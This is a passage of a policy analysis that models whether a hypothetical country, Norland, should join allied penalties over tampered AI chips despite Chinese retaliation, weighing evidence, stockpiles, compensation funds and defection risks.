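When the EU responds alone, it loses more income than China at every level of restriction tested. When its close trading partners join in, the losses are more even and China succeeds in fewer cases. EU tariffs on China's low-tech goods deter China more effectively than restrictions on high-tech exports.

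In Wolf's model, partners gain slightly if they stay out but lose income if they help. Wolf therefore thinks the EU would have to offer them substantial compensation, or at least promise to support them in return. A joint threat may need a compensation fund even if nobody carries it out.

Wolf assumes that each side knows how much loss the other will accept, so coercion either succeeds or never starts, but real governments can misjudge each other. If the accused state defies the allies' joint threat and the quarrel escalates, Norland's loss could grow from 10 to 14, and its expected cost would be 3.5. With only a quarter of Norland's loss repaid, the joint threat makes punishment worthwhile only if the chance that retaliation escalates in this way is below about 28 per cent.

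### Doubtful evidence

So far Norland has been certain that the accused state tampered with the chips. Suppose it now thinks the evidence has an 80 per cent chance of being right. If it is wrong, the coalition will have punished an honest customer, and Norland puts its own share of the damage at 2. Punishing is then worth

0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2 = 2

B therefore falls from 3 to 2. Norland would stay out even if stocks prevented 40 per cent of its loss and allies repaid half the rest, because its expected cost, 2.8, would still exceed B. To join, it would have to be more than 96 per cent sure of the evidence, or expect its allies to repay more than 72 per cent of the remaining loss.

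Better insurance can therefore make up for weaker evidence, which is a risk as well as a benefit. If stocks and compensation covered every euro of retaliation, Norland's expected cost would be only the 1 billion in lost sales, and it would punish when it was just over 60 per cent sure. Covering only penalties that follow a joint finding would limit this risk.

Further laboratory work could make Norland more certain, but the accused state could use the time to replace altered chips or start slowing mineral exports. The coalition might do better to suspend new chip deliveries while the laboratories finish. But a suspension could provoke the same retaliation, so Norland's protection would have to begin as soon as deliveries stop.

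### Premiums already paid

Norland will probably have paid into the stockpile and the compensation fund for years before inspectors find anything. Suppose it has paid 0.1 billion a year for five years. It cannot recover this 0.5 billion whether it punishes or not, so the money should not affect its choice. If Norland added these payments to its expected cost of 2.8 billion, it would get 3.3 billion and wrongly decide not to punish.

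However, A would include any future payments Norland had to make because it took part, such as the cost of refilling the stockpile or a higher premium.

Premiums do matter when Norland decides whether to join the scheme. With full confidence in the evidence, protection makes punishing worth 0.2 more than staying out (3 − 2.8). If inspectors find tampering about once every ten years, that gain averages only 0.02 a year, a fifth of the premium. Norland would need other reasons to join, such as access to chips or protection in unrelated disputes. It might also hope that a well-protected coalition would deter tampering, so nobody had to impose a penalty.

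Members that join for these other benefits may still refuse to punish tampering, unless they would lose their protection in later disputes by refusing.

### A small exposed member

A small member may be easy to single out and may have little effect on the penalty. Suppose its B is 1, A is 0.3, q is 0.8 and L is 8. If stocks prevent 40 per cent of the loss and allies repay half the rest, its expected cost is about 2.2, more than twice the benefit.

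Its allies would have to repay about 82 per cent of the remaining loss. If retaliation came, this would cost them 3.9 billion, or about 0.44 billion each if split equally among nine members. They might find this worthwhile if the small member made an essential part. Otherwise, they could excuse it from the penalty.

However, a small state may not depend much on trade with China. After Lithuania angered China in 2021, its exports to China fell within two months to 0.17 per cent of their normal level. But the OECD found that the effect on the whole economy was limited, because China had never been a major market. A small state like this might need help for only a few industries.

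A small member could also ask to join the penalty later. Quah (2026), in *US Economic Statecraft, Asian Economic Diplomacy*, describes four ways countries respond to economic pressure from a great power. They can acquiesce or resist, which takes effect at once, or they can adapt at home and work with other countries, which builds resilience for later. A country may therefore give way at first to gain time.

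If the small member used a delay to build stocks that prevented 70 per cent of its loss, its allies would need to repay only about 64 per cent of the remaining loss. But it might not find enough to buy. In the first half of 2026 Japan bought yttrium from 12 countries and territories besides China, up from three in the same period of 2024, but these purchases did not make up for the lost Chinese supply.

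The wording of the penalty might help a little. Quah notes that Japan avoided naming China as the target when it aligned its chipmaking controls with those of the United States in 2023. The small member could similarly apply a general rule against any buyer that tampers with chips. The accused state would still know who had been penalised, but might find retaliation harder to justify.

### A large member

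A large member may punish without compensation. Suppose its participation is essential to the penalty, so its B is 7. Punishing would lose it 2 in chip sales and raise the chance of retaliation, which would cost it 15, by 50 percentage points. Its expected cost would be 9.5 without stocks, so it would stay out. Stocks that prevent half of the loss from retaliation reduce the expected cost to 5.75, which is less than B, so it punishes.

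The large member is therefore 1.25 billion better off if it punishes, and could spend up to that amount on helping others. This would cover only about two-fifths of the 3.1 billion that allies should expect to pay the small exposed member, allowing for the chance that retaliation never comes. If the others asked the large member to pay the full 3.1 billion, it would have reason to leave.

Size doesn't guarantee that a government will hold out, either. China's response to American tariffs may have helped push Washington into talks by May 2025, according to the Swedish Institute of International Affairs (2025). A large state with valuable exports also has more to offer in a separate deal.

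### When the largest member defects

Suppose the coalition's largest member provides half of the compensation fund. Norland imposes the penalty because it expects its allies to repay half of its remaining loss. The largest member then makes a separate deal and withdraws its money, so Norland can expect only a quarter of that loss to be repaid. Its expected cost rises from 2.8 to 3.7 after it has already punished the accused state.

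Norland should therefore consider this risk before deciding whether to punish. If the largest member keeps up the chip ban but may withdraw from the fund, Norland should punish only if it thinks the chance of withdrawal is below about 22 per cent.

It would be much worse if the largest member also resumed chip sales. The accused state could then replace most of what it had lost, and Norland's participation might be worth only 0.8 billion, less than the 1 billion it gives up in component sales. Even perfect protection against retaliation would not make the penalty worthwhile. If Norland thought the chance of such a deal was more than about 6 per cent, it would do better to stay out from the start.

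The risk is plausible. ECFR notes that three earlier trade truces between the United States and China were short-lived, and warns Europe against relying on Washington to negotiate on its behalf.

The remaining members could prepare for a defection by requiring every member to pay into the fund in advance and allowing no withdrawals during a dispute. Norland would then still receive half of its remaining loss. They could also plan counter-measures that did not depend on the American market. Wolf counts as partners only countries whose trade agreements with the EU remove nearly all tariffs, which excludes the United States. The model thus gives some reason to think that the others could deter coercion without American help, although it does not cover a dispute over AI chips. But if the largest member resumed chip sales, neither measure would restore the value of the penalty.

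### Which values could a government measure?

A government could calculate some of these values from records but would have to guess others.

| Value | How a government could estimate it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A, the cost of the penalty | Company sales to the accused state | Companies may find other buyers |
| L, the loss without protection | Trade models and figures from earlier restrictions | Nobody knows how long the restriction will last |
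| s, the share that stocks prevent | Audits of tonnage, grade and refining capacity | Companies keep their stocks confidential |
| k, the share that allies repay | Written rules and money already in the fund | Allies may dispute that there was retaliation |
| Chance that the evidence is right | Blind tests of inspectors | Tests cannot show who ordered the tampering |
| q, the added chance of retaliation | Earlier disputes and intelligence | There are few comparable cases |
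| B, the benefit of taking part | Whether the offender could buy elsewhere | The value of upholding a rule is partly a political judgement |

Estimates of L already exist for some disputes. In January 2026, the Nomura Research Institute estimated that China's rare earth restrictions could cost Japan about 17 billion dollars over a year, according to investingLive. That is roughly 0.4 per cent of Japan's annual output. Analysts can later check such forecasts against company accounts. Sugiyama and Suzuki (2026) reported in *Corporate Japan's rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed* that, by July, corporate filings suggested the shortage was starting to affect the wider Japanese economy.

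The value of s depends on how long stocks would last, so auditors would have to test it against both short and long restrictions. In January 2026, for example, one Japanese electronics company had about six months of rare earths in stock.

The coalition could test its inspectors before a crisis. A friendly laboratory could alter some chips, damage others with heat and mix them with normal ones. If the inspectors wrongly identified 5 of 100 heat-damaged chips as altered, members would have measured a 5% false-positive rate for heat-damaged chips.

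There is no similar test for q, partly because nobody can count the cases that deterrence prevented. European officials have claimed that China has attempted no similar coercion since the Anti-Coercion Instrument came into force, according to the Chartered Institute of Export & International Trade's *Have your say on the UK’s approach to countering economic coercion*. The Nexperia export block contradicts that claim only if it counts as coercion, so even the list of past cases depends on disputed judgements about motive.

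But Norland does not need an exact figure for q, the added chance of retaliation. If stocks prevent 40 per cent of its loss and it expects to recover half the rest, punishing is worthwhile as long as q is below 0.67. If it expects to recover only a quarter of the rest, the limit is 0.44. Norland's ministers may find it easier to agree that q is below one of these limits than to agree on a precise number.

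Such a limit is harder to find for B, because Norland's decision could be worth a great deal if the coalition is one member short of a critical number and almost nothing if it already has enough.
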